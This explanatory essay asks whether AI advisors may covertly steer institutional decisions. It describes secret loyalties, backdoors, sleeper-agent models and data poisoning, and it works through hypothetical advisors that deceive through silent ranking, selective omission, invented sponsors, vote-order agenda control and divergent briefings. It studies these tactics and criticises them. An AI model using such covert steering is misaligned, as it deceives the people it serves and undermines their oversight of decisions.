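# Should AI advisors ever steer institutional decisions without disclosing it?

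## What counts as undisclosed steering by an AI advisor

An AI advisor is an AI system whose analysis, drafts or recommendations contribute to a decision that people formally make. It might summarise evidence for a minister, draft a memo for a board or rank options for a committee, but it does not vote on the decision or sign it. A decision is institutional when people make it in the name of a body with its own procedures, such as a board, committee, ministry or legislature.

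Steering means shaping a decision toward an outcome favoured by the advisor or by someone acting through it. It is undisclosed unless the people making the decision know that it is happening, who is behind it, and what it is for.

### How AI gets into institutional work

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, list the mostly routine tasks that congressional staff give to AI: background research, memo drafts, bill summaries and first passes at correspondence. None of these tasks is a decision, but each one determines part of what a decision-maker later sees. An AI asked for policy options has to list one first, and an AI asked about the evidence has to select which facts to include. A staffer can rewrite a draft heavily and still keep its starting point. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial AI products as the public.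 Dillingham and colleagues argue this without measurements, though experiments on hidden AI persuasion have now measured parts of it.

In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountable algorithms, presents a preliminary study of the German, Swiss and British governments. Officials there use chatbots for research, summaries and new ideas. Some governments built their own, such as Redbox in Britain, GovGPT in Switzerland and LLMoin in Hamburg. Redbox had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. Officials keep consulting chatbots even though the tools change quickly.

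It is much harder to find out what officials type into chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. He gives it loose ideas, asks it to structure them and add two or three more, thinks over the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request for his official prompts, and his ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be sincere if "function" is defined narrowly enough. But a minister's thinking shapes what the ministry does, and no public register of government AI tools would show that a chatbot had supplied one of his ideas.

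AlgorithmWatch grants that bias and murky influence have always been part of government. One difference with AI is that a handful of models now serve offices in every branch, while a civil servant with a pet project slants only one department's papers. If many officials ask these models similar questions, the answers may converge and be mistaken for consensus.

### Who can steer through an advisor

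The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the organisation that deploys it and gives it standing instructions. The user is the person who consults it, usually without seeing those instructions. Redbox involved more than three parties. Accenture partly developed it as a wrapper around other companies' models, the government's own AI unit ran it, and civil servants consulted it.

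Developers, operators, users and outsiders can all steer an AI advisor. A developer can train a bias into the model, and an operator can produce the same bias with a line in the standing instructions. A user inside the institution can reword a question until the advisor produces the memo he wanted, then pass it to superiors as neutral analysis. Outsiders can plant text in a briefing document the advisor will read or in the material a developer trains on. According to Dillingham and colleagues, a surprisingly small number of tainted documents can implant a hidden trigger.

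An AI advisor can also lean toward an outcome because of dispositions it acquired in training, without anyone having asked for it. A model "favours" an outcome if its output reliably leans that way, even when the user's stated goals or other things that should change the answer have changed. The model doesn't have to have a wish or a plan.

Dillingham and colleagues describe three kinds of deliberately hidden objectives, taken from a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The bluntest is systematic ideological bias. The second is a backdoor, which makes the model act covertly only when a specific condition appears. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The third is a secret loyalty, which someone trains into the model so that it advances a particular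 actor's interests whenever the opportunity arises, without needing a trigger. For example, an advisor with a secret loyalty to a company could answer questions about school meals well and bias only its memo on that company's merger.

A developer might install a secret loyalty in a model for its own benefit, or a foreign state might manage to do so from outside. Dillingham and colleagues worry most about the executive branch of the government that uses the model, since it evaluates the models, buys them and controls export licences for the chips. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a second version of the same argument, adds that firms whose fortunes depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences. The government could then benefit from steering that nobody ordered. The argument rests on motive and means, however, and Dillingham and colleagues point to no deployed model in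 which anyone has found a secret loyalty.

### One memo, about a dozen health bills

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, gives the example of a legislative aide to a senator on the US Senate's HELP committee, which handles health, education, labor and pensions. The aide gives a chatbot a briefing on about a dozen health bills and asks for help with a memo recommending two or three of them as priorities for the next session. The senator wants bills that can pass and positions that are popular in her state, where her seat is not very safe.

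One bill in the stack deals with pandemic preparedness and offers little political benefit. Suppose the AI advisor favours it anyway, because it could do enormous good if another pandemic came.

If the advisor only scores every bill on the senator's two criteria, and the pandemic bill comes seventh, the advisor is informing her rather than steering her. Its answer may well influence what she does, but only toward the bills that score best on her own criteria.

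In Forethought's preferred answer, the advisor names the bills that fit, then raises the pandemic bill with the words "One thing I'll flag separately". It acknowledges that the bill probably does badly on both criteria, explains why it matters anyway, and returns to the question. Forethought builds its draft rules for AI advisors around answers like this. A couple of the chatbots it tried did mention the bill's importance, but only in passing. Flagging the bill is mild steering, since the advisor promotes an outcome that the senator's criteria do not favour. But it is ordinarily called open persuasion, because the advisor discloses it fully and relies on a reason that the aide can check and then ignore.

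Suppose the advisor puts the pandemic bill at the top of the list without comment. Every sentence in the answer can be true, but the aide asked for bills that meet two criteria and will naturally assume that the first one fits them best. Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, whether through a false statement or a misleading true one, so the ordering is deceptive if somebody chose it to create that impression. If the aide had asked for a few bills in no particular order, they would have less reason to assume the first was the best fit, and the case for calling the ordering deceptive would be weaker.

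The fact that some bill has to come first does little to justify silently ranking bills for effect. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle anyone to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Similarly, choosing an order for its effect is a different act from presenting a list whose order nobody chose, even though the two lists may look identical.

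Omission is harder to identify. Suppose the pandemic bill's strongest competitor is a bill on insulin prices, and the advisor's summary leaves out that several members of the other party support it. The summary contains nothing false, but the aide comes away thinking the insulin bill is harder to pass than it is. Any summary of a dozen bills leaves out nearly everything, so an omission alone proves little. The summary steers if the advisor would have included the same fact had it helped the pandemic bill.

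A plain falsehood is deception by any definition, as when the advisor writes that the pandemic bill has sponsors from both parties but it has sponsors from only one. Of all these tactics, this is probably the easiest for the aide to catch, because anyone can look up a bill's sponsors.

Finally, suppose the office gets its advisor from a vendor that has given the model standing instructions to promote the pandemic bill, because another of the vendor's clients makes vaccines. The aide might then read exactly the open flag that Forethought recommends. The aide would see that the advisor is promoting the bill, but not who wanted it promoted or why. An aide who would have been unconcerned by a chatbot's opinion might react quite differently to a vaccine maker's.

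Even if the advisor flags its suggestion openly to the aide, the senator, who makes the decision, may never learn of it. Suppose the aide agrees with the flag and writes a memo recommending the pandemic bill, without mentioning where the idea came from or that it fails her criteria. The senator then acts on steered advice without knowing it, even though the advisor was open with the aide.

### Tilts that nobody aimed

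An AI advisor can distort its advice without favouring a particular outcome. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests using prompts like those it expects officials to write. In one, the model had to answer emails from two politicians' offices preparing for a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The model told the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, which was worried about market concentration, that the case for strong regulation was better supported. It told the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, which was worried about compliance costs, that the case for caution was better supported. It expressed medium confidence in both answers.

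In another test, the model graded an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which the model described as a consistent opponent of nuclear power. Many people would instead give an argument extra credit for having convinced an opponent.

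AlgorithmWatch cautions that similar changes often made no difference and that the tests were too small to measure how common the effect is. The two results are still useful illustrations because neither is steering. The reply to the two politicians adapts to the reader, so it pushes no particular policy. The nuclear result is a quirk that could hurt any cause, depending on whose name is attached. Either could still spoil a decision, and fact-checking might not catch it.

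An unintended bias in an AI advisor becomes steering once someone knows about it and chooses to keep it. For example, a vendor is steering if it discovers that its model ranks pandemic bills too high, likes the result and leaves the model unchanged.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be hidden, and how much it overlaps with undisclosed steering depends on the answer.

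Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2021) criticises this view in *(Online) manipulation* but acknowledges its appeal. It fits how people ordinarily talk, and it distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and force. If an influence is open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what has gone wrong, and if the target goes along unwillingly, the influence begins to look like coercion.

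Klenk's first objection is that some manipulation is done openly. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. An AI advisor could treat the aide the same way, raising the pandemic bill in every reply and describing deaths in the next outbreak as the senator's responsibility. A defender of the hidden-influence view can call this pressure, or persuasion by bad reasons, rather than manipulation. That reply will not satisfy readers who find the guilt trip obviously manipulative, and the debate tends not to progress beyond this disagreement.

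Klenk's other objection is that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. If an advisor buries the insulin bill's support, and one aide fails to notice while another looks it up, the hidden-influence view implies that only the first aide was manipulated, though the advisor did the same thing to both. Klenk thinks that whether manipulation occurred should depend on the manipulator's conduct, not the victim's alertness. He also sees a practical danger that policy would drift toward educating targets, which is politically easier than restraining manipulators.

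The obvious fix is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk replies that some proponents of the hidden-influence view, including Susser and his co-authors, explicitly reject this. But their rejection does little to undermine the revised definition, and anyone writing rules for AI advisors would want to cover attempts anyway.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator, on this account, meets two conditions:

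- the manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something by means of a certain method; and
- the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Influence can be manipulative even if the target has excellent reasons to do what the manipulator wants, and even if the manipulator knows it. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. The silent ranking is manipulative by this test, because putting the bill first doesn't show the aide why pandemic preparedness matters, and whoever put it there was content with that.

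The account is so broad that much ordinary selling counts as manipulative, as does much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition; whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. Those who want the word to keep its usual implication of wrongdoing will see this as a serious drawback.

Klenk also applies the test to machines. In 2021 he suggested that most of them may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, since they cannot grasp what it is for something to be a reason. That premise is now dated, because current models will set out the reasons for and against a bill on request. It is more useful now to ask what their training or instructions select for. In Klenk's example of a meditation app, reminders pass the test if they show users their reasons to meditate and fail if they exist to maximise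 engagement. An advisor tuned so that offices keep renewing their subscriptions would be open to the same objection.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, defines manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state", which can be a false belief, an irrational desire or an emotion out of proportion to its object. An earlier version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also includes misdirected attention. That version matters for lists and summaries, which influence readers largely by directing their attention. On this definition, manipulation need not be secret. Noggle's example is the "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 US presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Viewers could see that it was meant to turn them against Barry Goldwater, yet people still cite it as a standard case of manipulation.

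Noggle raises a difficulty for views like his own, which usually define manipulation by what the manipulator believes about the reasons being offered. A campaign advertisement may be the work of dozens of people, so it is unclear whose beliefs count. The difficulty is also significant for AI, since a developer, an operator, a user and a model may all contribute to an advisor's memo. The developer may never have heard of the pandemic bill, and the vendor who wrote the instruction may sincerely think it is the best bill in the stack.

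The table sets the three views against the variants of the memo.

| What the advisor does | Undisclosed steering? | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: manipulation? | Klenk: manipulation? | Noggle: manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the pandemic bill openly, with its reason | No | No | No, if the flag is there to show the reason | No |
| Openly lays guilt on the senator in every reply | No | No | Yes, if any lever would have done | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced |
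| Lists the bill first without comment | Yes | Yes, unless the aide notices | Yes | Yes, if meant to pass for best fit |
| Leaves out support for a competing bill | Yes | Yes, unless the aide notices | Yes | Yes |
| Invents sponsors from both parties | Yes | Yes, unless the aide notices | Yes | Yes |
| Flags the bill openly on a vendor's secret instruction | Yes: source and aim | Yes | Depends why the vendor chose that argument | Depends whether false trust in the advisor counts |
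| Shifts its answer with the addressee, by accident | No, not steering | No, if hiding must be intended | No, nobody aims at an outcome | No, nobody attempts anything |

The dispute over how to define manipulation matters less than its length suggests. The silent ranking, the omission and the invented sponsors count as manipulation on all three views, except perhaps when an alert aide notices them. The views differ on the guilt trip, but it is disclosed, so a disclosure rule would not cover it however it is classified.

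The vendor's secret instruction is a difficult case because the argument that reaches the aide may be sound, and the aide may learn something true and important about pandemics. Most people in the senator's office would surely still object. If they are right to, it is because they didn't know whom they were listening to. Klenk's and Noggle's accounts cover that objection only if we stretch them, which is a good reason to keep undisclosed steering as a separate category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill recommends a similar approach for applied ethics in general, which is to find the specific feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

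On all three accounts, the harm occurs in one person's mind. Noggle also describes situational manipulation, which need not give anyone a false belief or change anyone's preferences. For example, a chairperson can arrange a series of votes so that the outcome he prefers has the best chance of winning. An AI advisor that drafts a committee's agenda is well placed to do the same.

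## How a group can be steered when no member is misled

A chairperson can arrange votes to suit himself without lying or hiding anything about the options. Each member can understand every option, vote for the one she prefers, and still help produce an outcome the chairperson picked in advance. Accounts of manipulation based on faults in one person's reasoning may therefore miss such cases.

A single person with a settled ranking cannot be steered this way. If the aide prefers the pandemic bill to the insulin bill, and the insulin bill to everything else, the pandemic bill wins whichever two she compares first. A committee that votes by majority may have no settled ranking, even when every member does.

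### Choosing the order of votes

Suppose a three-member committee can back only one of three bills, on pandemic preparedness (A), insulin prices (B) or rural hospitals (C). The members rank them as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Ana and Carla prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Each bill therefore beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French thinker who discovered it.

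The committee asks an AI advisor to draft an agenda, and the advisor favours A. It proposes a vote between B and C, followed by a vote between the winner and A. B wins the first vote with the support of Ana and Ben, and A then beats B with the support of Ana and Carla. An advisor that favoured C could have started with A against B, since A would win and then lose to C. One that favoured B could have started with A against C, since C would win and then lose to B. As long as everyone votes sincerely, the bill that enters last wins.

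The members probably assume that the advisor chose the order for convenience, and in that sense they are misled. But this false belief doesn't produce the result, because the same order drawn at random would have led to the same votes and the same winner.

Members can counteract an agenda if they know it and one another's rankings. Under the agenda that favoured A, everyone can work out in advance that A would beat B in the second vote but lose to C. The first vote, nominally between B and C, therefore decides whether A or C wins. Ana wants A, so she votes for B as before, and Carla votes for C. Ben likes B best, but he votes for C because B would lose to A, his last choice. C wins the first vote two to one and then beats A, so Ben's insincere vote has changed the result from A to C.

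This knowledge doesn't protect the committee, because an advisor that expects strategic voting can use a different agenda. Suppose A faces C first and the winner faces B. Carla sees that C would lose the final to B, her last choice, so she votes for A. A then beats B, and the advisor gets A again. The committee could draw lots, but it can't easily escape by voting on the order, since each order now leads to a known outcome and the majority preferences over orders form the same cycle.

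Agenda power has limits. If one bill would beat each of the others head to head, and everyone votes sincerely, that bill wins whatever the order of the votes. But the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that such a bill is rare when options differ along several dimensions, such as cost and coverage. When there is no such bill, a well-chosen series of sincere majority votes can lead to almost any outcome.

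### The flying club

In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on a large flying club that had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. According to their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

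Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, recalls that only one member knew the agenda was designed to get the club to choose that member's favorite fleet. Nobody had tested the theory behind the agenda, and the designers largely didn't know what the other members wanted. The club followed the agenda and chose that fleet.

Plott concedes that no one can ever settle whether the agenda caused the club's choice. A questionnaire after the meeting gave some evidence of members' preferences. The two researchers then ran laboratory votes on letters of the alphabet instead of aircraft. They used payments to give subjects similar preferences, adjusted to make the result a little harder to steer through the agenda. When they changed the agenda and held preferences fixed, the groups chose differently. Concluding that the agenda also changed the club's choice requires assuming that members' preferences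 were close to those in the laboratory and that they voted in the same way.

A more dramatic version of the story later appeared in *Engineering & Science*, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, which reprinted an account by the economist Charles Holt. In Holt's telling, the pair surveyed members before designing the agenda, the club's president kept trying to depart from it and kept being overruled, and the club asked both men to resign after they published the story in the *Virginia Law Review*. Plott told the magazine that this was wrong. He said he had never been a member, the survey came afterwards, and the club congratulated Levine on a job well done. His memory isn't fully reliable, since the 1978 article says that both men belonged to the club. But the accounts agree that the agenda was built to deliver a preferred fleet.

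Plott came close to defending the ethics of what he did when he recalled it to the magazine. Levine had asked him how to find the best decision, and Plott answered that no decision was "best" or "fair" because the outcome depended on the agenda. He then talked Levine into letting him design procedures that would be "fair" and would also lead to the decision Levine liked best. He expressed no regret. His argument has some force, because when preferences cycle, the group may have no true will for an agenda to override. But it doesn't follow that one member may secretly choose for everyone else. The club could have drawn lots, or Levine could have told the others what the agenda was likely to do and let them object.

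Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, extended this idea under the name "committee karate". Groups of ten had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator with a favourite could not remove options or bribe anyone, but could split the group into two subcommittees and decide who sat on each, who chaired it and which options it considered. Each subcommittee sent one option to a final vote of all ten. The administrator needed the favourite to win in its own subcommittee and the other subcommittee to send an option that the favourite could beat. The groups tended to choose the favourite, and participants thought the process was fair.

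Plott and Merlob wanted their design to look fair, though they acknowledge that an informed group might strongly reject both the design and its aims. Participants' approval is therefore poor evidence that a procedure is acceptable. The administrator also needs some idea of what members want, which Plott and Merlob suppose could come from interviews and private conversations. An AI advisor that ten members consult separately might get the same information from their questions and drafts.

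### Splitting the question

An advisor can also change a result by choosing what the committee votes on. Suppose a ministry's committee should fund a screening programme if and only if it works and the ministry can afford it.

| Member | Does it work? | Is it affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

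Each member's answers are consistent. Yet the panel funds the programme if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, and refuses if it votes directly on funding. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. On logically connected questions like these, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of members' views, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

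Voting on premises gives the panel reasons it can publish and apply to later cases, while voting on the conclusion avoids imposing a programme that most of the panel opposes. An AI advisor that turns a discussion into motions has to pick one, and so does an advisor that only writes the minutes. The advisor could truthfully report that most members found the programme effective and most found it affordable, or that most opposed funding it, and a minister who receives only one of these statements will probably act on it.

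Strategic voting works here as well. If Ben sees that the votes on the premises will decide the matter, he can block the funding by voting that the programme doesn't work, even though he thinks it does.

### Briefing members separately

In the vote on the three bills, an advisor that wanted C could have left the agenda that favoured A unchanged, told Ben how Ana and Carla ranked the bills, and let him work out how to vote. Everything Ben learned would be true, and he would get his second choice instead of his third. Ana would lose her bill without having received any bad advice.

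An advisor can also steer a group by choosing which merits of each option to show each member. Suppose a three-member board must choose between two suppliers. The first has three advantages and the second has two, all equally important. The advisor tells every member both advantages of the second supplier but only one of the first's, a different one for each member. Each member therefore prefers the second supplier, though together they know all five advantages, which favor the first. The advisor can even label each briefing as a selection, so that nobody mistakes it for the full file.

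Discussion often fails to correct this. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of four-person groups different parts of the information about candidates for student body president. Most groups did not choose the candidate who looked best on the full information, because people tended to discuss the facts they already had in common. The board would talk mainly about the second supplier's two advantages, which everyone had read.

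Briefing members differently is closer to ordinary deception by omission than agenda control is, since each member ends up with a lopsided picture of the suppliers. But it is harder to object to any single briefing, because a finance director normally gets more about costs than a medical director does. The problem is how the advisor distributed the facts, and someone would have to compare the briefings to see it. Briefings can also diverge unintentionally, as when AlgorithmWatch's test model gave two politicians' offices opposite readings of the evidence on AI regulation.

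### Several advisors that agree

A group may feel safer if it consults several AI advisors. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how such panels affect people's judgment, with 348 participants recruited online in Japan. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. They answered first, then read each AI's advice with a short explanation, then gave a final answer.

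The advisors were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote up their reasons. In the main study, 260 people received advice from one, three or five of them. Participants averaged 64% accuracy before advice. Their final answers were more accurate with three advisors than with one on income (about 74% against 71%) and on dating (68% against 64%), but there was no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisors did not significantly beat one on any task.

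How much the advisors agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often people with five advisors switched from their own first answer to the majority's when the two differed.

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI clearly reduced the panel's influence on participants' judgments about reoffending and dating, but the reduction for income was not statistically significant. Unanimity reduced accuracy most when the panel was wrong. When all three advisors in a panel were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When two of the three were wrong, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. In a second study, Tsuchiya and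 Baba gave the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy.

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. If five advisors are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 99%. Five copies of one advisor will also be unanimous, but they are right only 70% of the time. A reader who sees five matching memos can't tell whether they came from independent advisors or from copies. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy AIs to create an "artificial majority" far more easily than he could assemble human advisors who agree.

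Participants in this experiment decided alone, so it doesn't measure what happens when committee members discuss the advice they received. The problem could well be worse in a committee. Three members might each consult an advisor in private and honestly report that it recommended the same supplier. If all three advisors run on the same model, the committee has heard one opinion three times.

### When AI writes or speaks for the group

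AI systems have also drafted statements that groups adopt as their own. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their views on political questions. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used those predictions to pick one. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

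The system ran on a language model that is now several generations old, and current models write much better. The result still shows that people will accept an AI draft as a fair expression of what they jointly think. Tessler and colleagues did not test a system designed to favour an outcome, but such a system could steer the group because members choose among the statements they see. If several different statements could each win broad support, whoever generates the candidates has much the same power as whoever sets an agenda, and every member may sincerely endorse the result.

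Later work has put AI into the discussion itself, including on the side of people who are outnumbered. For *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four. In each group, three people played seniors and one played a junior whose bonus the seniors would decide. Background information led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one in which an AI openly raised its own counterarguments. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

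This is undisclosed steering with a sympathetic motive, and the seniors were misled only about who was speaking. The hidden relay was meant to protect the juniors but failed to. On a seven-point scale, their sense of psychological safety averaged 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with the open counterarguments and 3.17 with the hidden relay. They rated the overall experience 3.79, 4.92 and 2.92 respectively. Juniors using the relay did write somewhat more, but the difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test.

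The interviews suggest why, as one senior told Lee and colleagues, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior who hid behind the AI gave up the attention people pay to a human colleague, and the group dismissed her view. Only 24 juniors took part, split between the two versions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the open version did better, and groups sided with the seniors about 80% of the time overall.

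### What a group needs to know

If a person deciding alone knows that an advisor is pushing an outcome, on whose behalf, and why, she can protect herself fairly well by discounting the advice or looking for another source. A committee can know all of this about every memo and still not know that the order of the votes will decide the outcome.

Disclosure therefore needs to cover the procedure as well. Members should know who chose the list of options, the order of votes and the wording of the motions, and whether another reasonable choice would probably have changed the result. If the list of options is short, an AI advisor that knows the members' rankings can check in seconds whether the result would have changed. Members should also know when colleagues received different briefings, and be able to read them. If several advisors agree, members should know whether those advisors share a model,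 standing instructions or source documents. If an AI posts a comment in a discussion, members should know whether it may be passing on a colleague's view.

The whole committee also needs the disclosure before it adopts the procedure. Telling Ben alone about the other rankings moves the result to C. Telling everyone after the first vote is too late for Ana to object to the agenda.

Some of this conflicts with confidentiality. An advisor can warn that the order of votes may be decisive without publishing how each member ranks the bills, and a large body can announce that its AI sometimes relays anonymous dissent. Such an announcement wouldn't work in a group like the ones Lee and colleagues studied, because with three seniors who agree and one junior, the seniors would know exactly who was using the channel.

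## The publicity test and the philosophical defence of secrecy

An institution that announces that its AI sometimes relays anonymous dissent has disclosed the practice but kept each instance secret. Whether that is enough depends on what has to be public, and to whom. Philosophers usually begin with the publicity test, a principle Immanuel Kant put forward in 1795 in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*. Under this test, people who use a policy to influence others must be able to state it openly and defend it to those it affects.

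### Kant's principle

Kant writes that actions "relating to the right of other men" are unjust "if their maxim is ...". A maxim is the policy behind an act, and it fails this test if announcing it would defeat its purpose by provoking opposition from everyone. One of Kant's examples is a state that signs treaties but plans to drop them whenever its survival is at stake. If it published that policy, other states would refuse to ally with it. Because the test applies to policies, it doesn't require anyone to announce each act or confess a private motive.

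Failing the publicity test shows that a policy is unjust, but an unjust policy can still pass. Kant accepts this, because someone with far superior power has no need to hide his plans. An AI company whose model every ministry depended on could announce its biases and lose few customers. Kant adds a positive principle, which holds that policies are compatible with both justice and politics if they can succeed only when made public.

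Kant treats his principle as an axiom and never explains why a policy should be unjust merely because announcing it would ruin it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a surprise police raid on a local mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date but is hardly unjust for that reason. The entry favours the philosopher David Luban's revision of the principle, under which a policy's failure once announced counts against it only if people would frustrate it on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi have no such grounds, but the Senate aide does if she re-sorts her list by the senator's own criteria after finding that her AI advisor silently put the pandemic bill at the top.

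### Three readings, applied to the health bills

The most demanding reading of Kant requires actual disclosure. Zinkin (2016) finds in Kant's moral philosophy a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. On this reading, the silent ranking and the vendor's hidden instruction to promote the bill for a vaccine maker both fail. It is harder to judge a vendor that publishes its ranking policy on a web page the aide never visits. Anyone could know the policy, but that is much weaker than everyone knowing it and knowing that the others know. The aide and the senator both need the information before the aide uses the list.

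A looser reading requires only that the person doing the influencing be willing to disclose the policy. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, use a version of this test. But sincere willingness comes easily to people who believe in their cause. A developer who thinks the pandemic bill could save a million lives might gladly defend the silent ranking at a press conference. The ranking would still stop working as soon as aides heard about it, so the developer's willingness doesn't show that the policy could survive publication.

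On the third reading, a policy is acceptable if the people it affects would accept it under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant had an ideal and rational public in mind, so a real audience's verdict is only an approximation. The result depends heavily on who belongs to this public. In the health bills example, the senator would probably reject the silent ranking because she asked for something else. But the bill also affects everyone the next pandemic might kill, and an impartial public that included them might want it at the top by any means. The third reading is the easiest to abuse because the developer who wants to steer the memo also gets to imagine what this public would say.

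On any of these readings, the result can depend on how someone words the maxim. The silent ranking could fall under at least three:

- put the pandemic bill first in this memo and don't tell the aide why;
- move a bill up the list without comment if it could prevent a catastrophe;
- help senators choose bills that serve the public.

Whether a maxim passes the publicity test depends on how broadly it is worded, since announcing the narrowest version would defeat it and nobody would object to the broadest. The encyclopedia gives the example of courts that aim at peace but tell people they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think them just. Announcing that policy could defeat it, but the courts could announce a more general one, that officials may pursue one legitimate goal under the guise of another when this works best, without revealing any particular deception.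 Anyone who wants to steer secretly can keep generalising until the maxim passes.

A reasonable limit is that the wording must include whatever the affected people would object to. Here, they would object that the order of the list doesn't mean what the aide thinks it means. The middle wording includes this fact and fails the publicity test, because an office that heard it would stop trusting the order of any list.

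### Rawls and Bok

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes publicity a condition on the choice of principles. People choose their society's principles on the understanding that everyone will know them and know that others accept them. This rules out any principle that works only if most people are ignorant of it. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his condition doesn't directly settle how a chatbot may sort bills.

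In *Publicity in morality* (2010), the philosopher Brad Hooker defends a similar requirement that everyday moral rules be suitable for people to know widely, teach to others and use to justify their behaviour. A rule that lets advisors silently promote important bills does badly by this standard. If every office knew the rule, readers would learn very little from the order of a list, and the silent promotion would lose its effect. A rule that lets advisors openly flag important bills avoids this problem, because an aide who knows the rule can still learn something from the flag.

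Sissela Bok adapted the test to lies in *Lying* (1978). Liars, she argues, tend to overrate their reasons and underrate the damage, so their own conscience is an unreliable guide. They should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons on each side, and then ask how a public of reasonable people would respond, including people who take the side of the deceived. The advisor that invents sponsors from both parties fails at the first step, because it could have flagged the bill honestly.

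Bok is stricter about lies that governments tell for the public good. In a democracy, she accepts only deceptive practices that citizens can openly debate and consent to in advance. Under that standard, a developer can't justify an AI advisor's undisclosed steering by assuming that a senator would be grateful for it.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick came close to reversing Kant's principle. For a utilitarian, the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do secretly "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world".

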